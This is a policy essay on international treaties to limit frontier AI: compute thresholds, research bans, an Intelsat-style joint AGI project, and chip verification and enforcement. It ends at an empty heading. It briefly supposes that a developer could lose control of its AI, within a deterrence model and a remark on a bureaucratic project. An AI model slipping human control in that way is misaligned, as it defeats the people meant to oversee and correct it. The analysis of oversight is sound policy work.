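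The MIRI treaty counts post-training as training, and its limit of 10^23 FLOP for older models is meant to keep people from improving them too much. But 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in less than five months. The weights of many powerful models are already public, so someone violating the treaty could start from one of those models and skip the expensive initial training.

The treaty has no threshold for inference. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training if existing models could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable of either, but this assumption becomes less safe the longer governments wait.

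Aguirre proposes limiting inference to 10^20 operations a second for any one AI system. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that limit, so it would affect only enormous systems.

Aguirre's way of counting is also stricter about *distillation*, in which developers use a large model to produce training material for a small one. Suppose they trained the large model with 10^26 FLOP and the small one with 10^23. Aguirre would count both amounts towards the small model. The MIRI definition might count only the 10^23, because it covers computation that adjusts a model's weights. If a treaty left out the large model's computation, regulators could badly underestimate what the small model can do.

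### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must also slow improvements in AI methods. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. An international office would decide which restricted projects could go ahead under monitoring.

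States would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden work, and punish those who did it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

The best argument for these restrictions is that without them, governments could eventually have to monitor home computers or give up the limit. A home computer that performs 10^14 operations a second and uses half of that for training could do about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, that would be enough within about six years to train a model that first took 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues regard monitoring home computers as morally undesirable and possibly not feasible, and would rather restrict a small group of researchers.

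The size of the group depends on whom one counts. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, so ending publication and funding might stop much of the research. These measures would be less effective against a government that wanted its own researchers to continue in secret.

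A ban on AI research faces a serious free speech objection. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made much information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule was constitutional. A ban on AI research would cover a far larger and more open field than nuclear weapons research.

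An authoritarian government could also use the list of monitored researchers to silence critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some danger of this, but argue that superintelligence could put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology, which would be a worse threat to freedom. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would start long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

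General and specialised research would also be hard to separate. A better method for training models to read X-rays might also work for a general-purpose model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an important invention can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so officials might not recognise it. They would have to choose between a narrow ban that missed some dangerous ideas and a broad one that stopped a lot of harmless work.

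How much of this is necessary depends on where future gains come from. If most of them need ever-larger computers, a limit on computation would prevent many of them, and lighter research rules might be enough. If small laboratories can keep finding threefold gains with a few chips, a fixed threshold probably could not last without restrictions on research.

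## One international developer in place of many restricted ones

A government that accepts limits on computation and research still has its own chips and AI engineers, so other governments have to keep checking what it does with them. An international monopoly, like the one the 1946 plan proposed for atomic energy, would move the most advanced AI from national control to a single jointly controlled body.

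### Why one developer might need less monitoring

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, though states might lose some sovereignty.

Suppose China has a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips. Under a training limit, it could use them to run existing models or forecast the weather, but not to train a model above the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips are doing, which may mean reading code and logs and working out whether several small jobs are parts of one large training run. Under a strict monopoly, China could not have a cluster that size, so inspectors who found one could establish a violation without looking at any code.

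The drawback is that China would depend on an international body for its most advanced AI, including any that its economy or defence came to need. Emery-Xu and colleagues' proposal would still require tracking chips, and the body might control the supply chains that make them. Having a single developer would also save less inspection work if states kept large data centres for everyday AI. Chips that run models can often train them too, so inspectors would again have to check what the chips were doing.

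Emery-Xu and colleagues also hope that a large enough lead would deter rivals without the threat of punishment. If bigger projects keep getting better results, the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and get so far ahead that even another great power would see no point in trying to catch up. A training limit could instead hold several states just below the limit, each tempted to cheat or cut corners on safety.

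But a rival can be far behind and still be dangerous. If the joint project has ten times as much computation as a rival, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rival could match the project's present model in a little over two years. The project would have a better model by then, but its lead would offer little protection if a model as capable as the old one could help someone design a biological weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that some form of global verification would be necessary in that case. Their argument is therefore strongest if only the very best AI is dangerous. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a small club of AI powers is most feasible.

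### Joint laboratories with different jobs

A joint AI project can operate without a monopoly. Ho and colleagues describe four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, and an AI Safety Project would research ways to make AI safer.

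The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. It could follow the example of Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries. The Collaborative might, for example, pay a company to build an AI model that works well in Swahili, or give countries access to its technology if they regulated AI more strictly. But the most useful general-purpose systems can also be dangerous, so spreading the benefits could spread the danger. Ho and colleagues would restrict the movement of model weights, but tighter restrictions would limit what members could do with the technology.

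The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It resembles CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Companies might refuse to share their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Under both designs, companies could keep building their own frontier AI.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is much stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and combines a joint laboratory, called GUARD, with a ban on competitors. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's director says the plan's last phase would develop powerful AI as a tool, without building superintelligence. One reader suggested that GUARD sell shares in itself and subscriptions to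 its models, which might win over the industry but would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to build more capable models. ControlAI's later *The Direct Institutional Plan* starts with national laws, which the group hopes will build pressure for a treaty.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose combining a monopoly with ordinary regulation. States would license higher-risk AI under common standards, only a joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. This limits the monopoly to the work that seems to need it, but someone would have to assign each model to a tier before it was built.

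People often call a joint frontier project a "CERN for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that the comparison has a serious flaw and suggests other precedents with both civilian and military uses. One is the jet engine that France's Safran and America's GE Aerospace built together. Another is the satellite organisation Intelsat, which became the basis for the most detailed proposal for a joint AI project.

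### How Intelsat divided its votes

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members got votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent as others joined.

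That would have let the Americans decide everything, except that fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with the support of just those three countries, so European governments could only delay such decisions.

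For about nine years, this arrangement maintained American leadership and a fair amount of allied consent. COMSAT, a private company that the American government created, managed the system. The United States also got the high-orbit satellites it wanted, which worked with cheaper ground stations and could serve developing countries. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and its members made most decisions unanimously.

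European governments accepted the 1964 terms partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival system, though they considered threatening to build one, and partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, ended COMSAT's management after a transition and made it easier to set up regional systems. The allies gained influence mostly by reducing American control.

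Intelsat is also weaker evidence for a monopoly than for shared control. Armed forces kept their own satellites, and the Soviet Union launched a small rival system in 1971. These exceptions did little harm to a telephone network, but an AI monopoly that left out the armed forces and a rival superpower would fail at its main purpose.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making AI chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

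| | Intelsat on its 1964 terms | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | Member states, through their investments | States, companies and individuals, but only states vote |
| **American votes** | 60.1 percent at first | 52 percent |
| **Major decisions** | United States plus 12.5 percent, sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| **Location** | Satellites in orbit, with ground stations in member countries | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries |
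| **Technical secrets** | Free access for members | Encrypted weights, with a part held by each founder |
| **Benefits** | Satellite service and returns on investment | Returns on investment, with 10 percent of equity reserved for cooperative countries |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but not major ones, such as choosing the company that builds the AI, setting its basic goals, releasing it and amending the treaty. The budget is not listed as a major decision, although it needed allied votes at Intelsat.

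How much the allies could restrain the United States depends on whether non-voting shares count toward the two-thirds majority. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent, for a total of 67 percent, just over two-thirds. If every share counted, the United States would need almost all the founding votes or help from later investors. But companies could buy non-voting shares. If they bought the 23 percent on sale and those shares were not counted, the American 52 percent would be more than two-thirds of the votes. Only the separate rule that six of the nine founders must agree would then restrain the United States. Negotiators would do well to rely on that rule, because nobody could get around it by selling shares.

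Countries outside the project could also benefit if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap access to approved models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty, and a share of the reserved equity. The treaty would divide half of that equity equally among countries and half by population. India has about 18 percent of the world's people and would get about 0.9 percent of the project. That would benefit India, but it may not look like a fair share of a technology that could do most human work.

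Forethought's project would speed AI up at first by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival of AGI in exchange for a lead large enough to let the developers pause for months at the most dangerous stage. The draft treaty also lets members train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project if they get approval and accept checks that the models cannot do much AI research. Those checks would bring back some of the intrusive inspection that a monopoly is meant to avoid.

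China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it as one. Excluding China from the founders is a serious weakness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A project with an American majority and training runs ten times the usual size could easily provoke it. Forethought itself counts racing or conflict with China among the disadvantages of this design compared with a global project led by the United Nations, which it considers less feasible.

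### If the host country seizes the project

If the project builds AGI, the American government might then send troops into the data centres on its territory. Forethought proposes two defences against this. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

The encryption would protect a stored copy of the model better than a running one, because the weights normally have to be decrypted inside the computer before the model can work. Soldiers who arrived while it was running might get a usable copy. Secure chips could make this harder, if they could withstand a government with months to take them apart. Letting any founder use the kill switches alone would allow one angry government to stop the whole project, but requiring several founders to agree would give the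 host more time to disable the switches.

Even if the seizure failed, the United States would still have half the chips and probably most of the engineers. A training run that took three months on all the project's chips would take about six on half of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. Large training runs could require digital keys from several powers, so that no country could start one alone. The project could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The second idea is crude but doesn't depend on untested cryptography. It works much better in a small country than in the United States, where an attack would risk nuclear war. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States to make Washington more likely to join, but this would also make the project easier to seize.

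The allies do have some leverage. Chip factories depend on Dutch machines that currently have no substitute, and Forethought suggests that the Netherlands and other suppliers could threaten to withhold equipment. The allies could also threaten to build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership among middle-ranking "bridge powers", with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

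The allies have most of this leverage before AGI exists. Once the United States had enough chips and a system that could do the work of its allies' engineers, it would need the allies much less. Intelsat started with interim terms, and its members could renegotiate them because the American lead was shrinking. Forethought also proposes interim terms, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first, but AGI might widen the American lead. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage, so for now the allies would be relying heavily on American goodwill.

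### Members who learn and then leave

A country could also join, send its best engineers, and leave after three years with what they had learned. Encryption protects the model's weights but not what the engineers remember. If they remember a better training method, their country might be able to build a similar model with far fewer chips.

Forethought proposes that members cut off AI-related trade, including sales of frontier chips, with any country that leaves and trains a forbidden model. This would strongly deter Canada, but would deter China less if China could make enough chips itself.

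The other remedy is to share less. In its Intelsat study, Forethought suggests full technical access for a small founding group and limited access for later members. Emery-Xu and colleagues would consider keeping training methods secret. Both measures would make leaving less useful, but governments would be paying for a project they could not properly inspect. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, and European countries later used a rival regional system, which was healthy competition in the satellite industry.

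### A project with no competitors to find its mistakes

If one company's safety test has a flaw, a rival or an outside researcher may discover it. In a monopoly, the people who designed the test might be almost the only ones able to check it. Suppose the monopoly's staff had a 70 percent chance of catching a serious flaw. A second, independent team of the same quality would reduce the chance of missing it from 30 percent to 9 percent. The real benefit would be smaller, because teams with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

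Forethought acknowledges that centralising development could reduce innovation, and that a bureaucratic project might be incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. Its main reply is that competition pushes developers to rush. A project with a secure lead could spend six months investigating a strange result, a delay that a company only two months ahead of its rival might not risk.

The project could also keep some internal competition. Forethought would allow contracts with several companies, so one could build a model while another was paid for finding faults in it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's board set red lines for how much authority automated research systems may have, with closer oversight as they speed up the work. These rules are sensible, but the board would depend on its staff for information. An independent body like Ho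 and colleagues' AI Safety Project would be a better check if it had full access to the models and did not depend on the developer for funding.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that rejects the monopoly. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries developed AI over perhaps a decade. Outsiders could still catch a developer's mistakes, and no single government would host the whole effort. But inspectors would have to watch each company closely enough to know that none was secretly speeding up.

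## How states would audit one another

Inspectors can only monitor AI companies and governments if they know where the chips are and what they are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that whether states accept an AI agreement can depend on whether they can check that others comply. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide this checking into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that declared chips do only what their operators report, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock.

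An audit would begin with each state's own account of its chips. Other states would compare that account with outside evidence, visit the sites, monitor the work and talk to the people who do it.

### Declaring chips and sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives each state 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The register records where the chips are, how many there are of each type, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. States update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction.

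A register lists only what a state admits to having, but it makes lying riskier. If Canada declares six sites and an intelligence agency finds a seventh, Canada has broken the treaty even if the chips there are switched off.

Declaring chips also reveals how much computing power each company and military has. States have accepted similar exposure before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, members of that convention declare weapons and related facilities they have had at any time since 1946. A similar rule for AI would make states explain what became of chips they no longer have.

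The 120-day deadline looks too short for small clusters. Scher and colleagues give a slower timetable in an appendix to the draft:

| H100-equivalents in a cluster | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Auditors would register clusters of each size shortly before they could finish a banned training run, except for the very largest clusters. This schedule is sensible, but it contradicts the 120-day rule in the treaty text.

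### Checking the declarations from outside

Sales records are a good place to start because few companies make the important parts. Three firms, for example, produce the fast memory that AI chips need. If distributors sold 60,000 chips to Canadian customers and Canada declared 40,000, Canada would have to explain the other 20,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think auditors could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, still enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities.

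Sales records reveal companies' customers and purchases, so Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign auditors check only samples. The records are least useful for finding smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes also checking customs and bank records. A surge of chip imports into a region with no declared site large enough to use them would be a reason to investigate.

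Large data centres are also hard to hide because of the electricity they use. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with 10,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts and cooling equipment that is unusually large for the site's size, which satellite images can show. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classifies such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that level, though four is a tiny sample and intelligence agencies may do better.

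Electricity records have the same weakness at small scales. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, by one estimate, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. That is roughly what 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much too.

States can do most outside observation without permission, and it reveals few of the observed state's secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it can find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide one, they think nobody can fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000, though one near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

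The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, far below the number outsiders can reliably detect. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in 12 days. One of 10,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in four months, about the scale of the largest runs in early 2026.

### Why the old chips matter

Scher and colleagues would have states track old chips as well as new ones, even though tracking only new chips would be much easier and new chips will soon outnumber the old. They reason that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 100 million chips, a hidden million would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent of it but could still train the same models.

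They also don't think voluntary declarations would be enough. The United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, and that suspicion could destroy the agreement. With current technology, inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if auditors track every new chip from the factory, hidden stocks cannot grow, so auditors need to search for them only when a state joins. An old stockpile would also wear out, since AI chips typically last a few years. Better training methods could make up for some of the lost computing power, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

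### Inspecting sites and monitoring chips

An inspector inside a data centre can recognise it at once, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. Choosing which building to enter is harder. If a country has 3,000 buildings that could hold 100 chips, and one of them secretly does, 20 random inspections a year would have a 0.7 percent chance of finding it, so inspectors need a tip.

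Visits can expose a company's hardware and security arrangements, and sometimes military secrets. The draft therefore allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on these limits, but they would weaken inspection at the military facilities where a secret state project is most likely.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine how the chips are being used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals. Cameras are less informative in a data centre, because a chip looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

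Auditors could instead limit the connections between chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model. They could also keep accounts of the computation. The operator would declare every job, auditors would rerun a sample to check that the results matched, and power meters would help show whether the declared jobs made up all the work the chips had done.

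The accounts would have to be very accurate. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s running at half their capacity perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is about 4 percent of that, so auditors who could explain 95 percent of the month's work might still miss a banned run.

Rerunning jobs exposes the most valuable secrets, including code, training data and model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning them on small computer clusters that both sides help to secure, with automated checks that reveal only whether the declaration was true.

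If the auditors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. Inspectors can already confirm that chips are off. Because a full shutdown is always available, Koopmanschap and Barten think that controlling known chips is technically manageable. A shutdown would be expensive for a company with billions of dollars of hardware.

Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check whether a permitted model is doing forbidden AI research than to check whether someone is training a new model.

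### Interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers

A better training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so chip audits could miss it. The draft lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or work on related ones. Officials could also track where these researchers work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations.

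Interviews can reveal contradictions between what a laboratory declares and what its staff remember. They can also expose trade secrets. An official from the researcher's own country may sit in to prevent misconduct, but this would make it much harder for the researcher to accuse the government. Baker and colleagues note that even private interviews work only if people cannot lie convincingly.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no foreign inspector would know to ask about. The draft forbids retaliation against them, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. The nuclear safeguards rules have no comparable protection.

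Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Scher and colleagues warn that other states may see such payments as bribing citizens to betray their country.

Whistleblowing is a better safeguard against large secret projects than small ones, because more people are in a position to report them. If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. Both figures would be lower if staff were loyal or frightened.

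### Separate American and Chinese audits

Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own audit alongside the one run by the treaty's technical body. The body would have to give both countries everything it received.

Scher and colleagues expect that neither power would accept anyone else's conclusion about its main rival. The American Joint Chiefs had the same doubts about foreign inspectors in 1946. Both powers also have satellites, informants and electronic surveillance that a new organisation could not easily reproduce, and they would use them whatever the treaty's terms.

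A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules. The paper compares this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet nuclear arms control. If this is right, a treaty that relied on China's own regulators would be worthless to the United States. The argument is weaker against a treaty that let American agencies check China's compliance themselves.

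Separate audits could still reach opposite conclusions, which would deadlock the draft's two-member council. Other countries would be worse off. Brazil, for example, would have to let the technical body pass its data to both powers, but would have far less intelligence of its own to check the two powers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) expresses hope that trusted and confidential checks could reduce tension between states, and most states would need a shared body they trusted for such checks.

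### What inspectors achieved under earlier treaties

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but its worst failures have involved undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which they had visited for years, had been running a large secret weapons programme.

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reached Natanz in February 2003, and by November Iran had admitted developing enrichment technology for 18 years. Iran's agreement with the agency did not yet require it to declare an unfinished plant, but it did require Iran to report nuclear material, and Iran had imported and processed some without doing so. The inspectors established much of what had happened after the outside group's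 tip.

In North Korea the inspectors found the first evidence themselves, when samples they took in 1992 did not match the government's account of its plutonium. When the agency demanded access to two suspected sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspection worked better between the United States and Russia, which were counting large missiles that both sides already knew about. START I led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and both countries had cut their deployed warheads to the treaty's limit of 6,000 by December 2001. Under its successor, New START, they carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them.

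Russia refused to readmit American inspectors under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The inspections never resumed. American satellites could still count Russian missile silos, but inspectors could no longer check how many warheads a missile carried. An AI treaty would have the same weakness. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States could still see China's largest data centres but would quickly lose track of what the chips inside were doing.

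The chemical weapons inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But some nerve agents were kept or made despite the ban. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile that September. Six months later, attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

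Inspectors under these treaties seem to have been good at checking what states declared and much worse at finding what they left out. The record is incomplete, though, because nobody knows how many governments cheated successfully or how many decided not to cheat because they feared being caught. A cluster of 1,000 AI chips is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant, but far harder to hide than a bottle of nerve agent because it needs about a megawatt of power.

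### A surprise inspection that is hard to stop

A state that suspects another of hiding an undeclared site needs a way to have it inspected that the other state's allies can't block. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory, and the member being inspected has no right to refuse.

The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of 41 votes. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision.

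Suppose both states sit on the council. Of the other 39 members, 12 support the inspection, 15 oppose it and 12 abstain to avoid offending anyone. If the inspection needed a majority of the council, it would fall nine votes short. Under the convention it goes ahead, because its opponents are 16 votes short of stopping it. A powerful suspect can often persuade nervous governments to abstain, but under this rule their abstentions help the inspection go ahead.

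Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on this system, but their draft reverses its most valuable feature by letting the United States or China veto an inspection of itself or of a friendly country. The inspected state must also approve the inspection team's members. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Great powers may want this protection because a rival could use inspections to look for military secrets. The annual limit already reduces that danger, and letting the host cover unrelated equipment, as the chemical weapons treaty does, could reduce it further. A better rule for a two-member council would let either member start an inspection and require both to agree to stop it. China could still refuse entry to inspectors, but it would have to do so openly. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat such a refusal as a sign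 of a violation, and that the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation.

The AI draft would get inspectors into a site faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The convention can give a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. The draft allows 24 hours from the council's decision, and during that time officials may search people and vehicles leaving. Speed matters more for chips because they are easier to move than a chemical plant.

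A good default does not help if no state requests an inspection, and none did in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser that finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand for inspection in return. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting its technical staff start an inspection automatically whenever a country's sales records and register differ by more than a set number of chips.

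### What works now and what is still research

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of chips, three of which rely on people and three on technology. The table also lists methods for finding chips and sites.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and site visits | Who bought chips, and whether declared chips are present | Usable now |
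| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but weak below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites, secret research and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Research |
| Power meters and other sensors, with rerun jobs | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computation | Research |
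| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Some features exist, but states could probably defeat them |

One advantage of the devices and sensors is that engineers could attach some versions to existing chips. Features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise results, but a government would have to trust a chip that its rival might have designed or made. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it was published. They think adding such features to old chips might take one or two years if auditors were already tracking the chips.

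Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of these solutions have not been built or tested. Until they are, the researchers expect that states could get around the technical methods. They call for pilot projects and for independent teams to try to break the equipment before a treaty depends on it.

Better monitoring equipment would mainly let known chips keep running with fewer inspectors and less exposure of secrets. It would do little to help find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight detailed proposals gave more attention to controlling known chips than to finding unknown ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls, but they don't conclude that research should focus on that search, because progress there may be harder.

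Other proposals would audit developers as well as hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends audits of models, information security and company governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argued that governments can restrict how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that let companies report their compliance and independent auditors verify it. This is plausible for companies that give auditors access, but a secret government laboratory would not hire an auditor.

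## What happens when a state breaks the rules

If auditors discover a forbidden training run, somebody still has to stop it. A government considering cheating will therefore weigh how likely other governments are to find out in time and how they would respond.

### How good an audit has to be

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses C if the others catch it in time. If the chance that they catch it is q, its expected gain is (1 − q)G − qC. The state therefore expects to gain from cheating only if q is less than G/(G + C).

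| Gain from success | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of detection | 50 percent |
| 9 times the cost | 90 percent |
| 99 times the cost | 99 percent |

A country that exceeds a fishing quota gets some extra fish, and a large enough fine can cancel that gain. But a leader who believes that superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others fits the last row of the table. Raising the detection rate from 50 to 95 percent would not change that leader's decision. The Joint Chiefs' remark in 1946 that 99 percent effectiveness was no guarantee makes sense if they thought of the bomb this way.

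Heavier penalties help up to a point. If a state gains 99 by cheating undetected, and what it loses if caught rises from 1 to 11, the detection rate needed to deter it falls from 99 to 90 percent. But the penalty has to hurt before the project succeeds, because a country that had become dominant could ignore it.

The other states also have to act on what auditors find. If auditors catch 95 percent of violations but governments respond to only half of those, the chance of stopping a violation is 47.5 percent, which is too low even for the first row.

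The formula leaves out the danger of the technology itself. Suppose a state gains 9 if its project succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught, but a state that finishes its project may lose control of the AI, in which case it loses 30. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 90 to 84 percent. At 20 percent it falls to 55 percent, and above about 23 percent the state can expect to lose by cheating even if it is never caught. Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore deter it more than a much better audit would.

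The formula also assumes that the rival is keeping the rules, so it leaves out the suspicion that drives an assurance problem.

### Penalties short of force

Other states can stop buying a violator's AI products or stop selling it chips, as proposed in the certification and Chips for Peace schemes. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could also restrain countries that never joined. Cutting off access works best against a country that doesn't yet have enough chips, because one that already owns 100,000 could finish a forbidden project with them.

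Broader sanctions can hurt any economy, but they are slow. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, nine years after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over it, while a large illegal training run might take weeks.

A treaty could punish violations faster by making penalties automatic. For example, chip shipments to a state might stop the day it refused to let inspectors in, and resume only when the whole council agreed.

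The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an automatic penalty. After a complaint, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so an automatic penalty still depends on states being willing to apply it.

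### The escalation ladder in the MIRI draft

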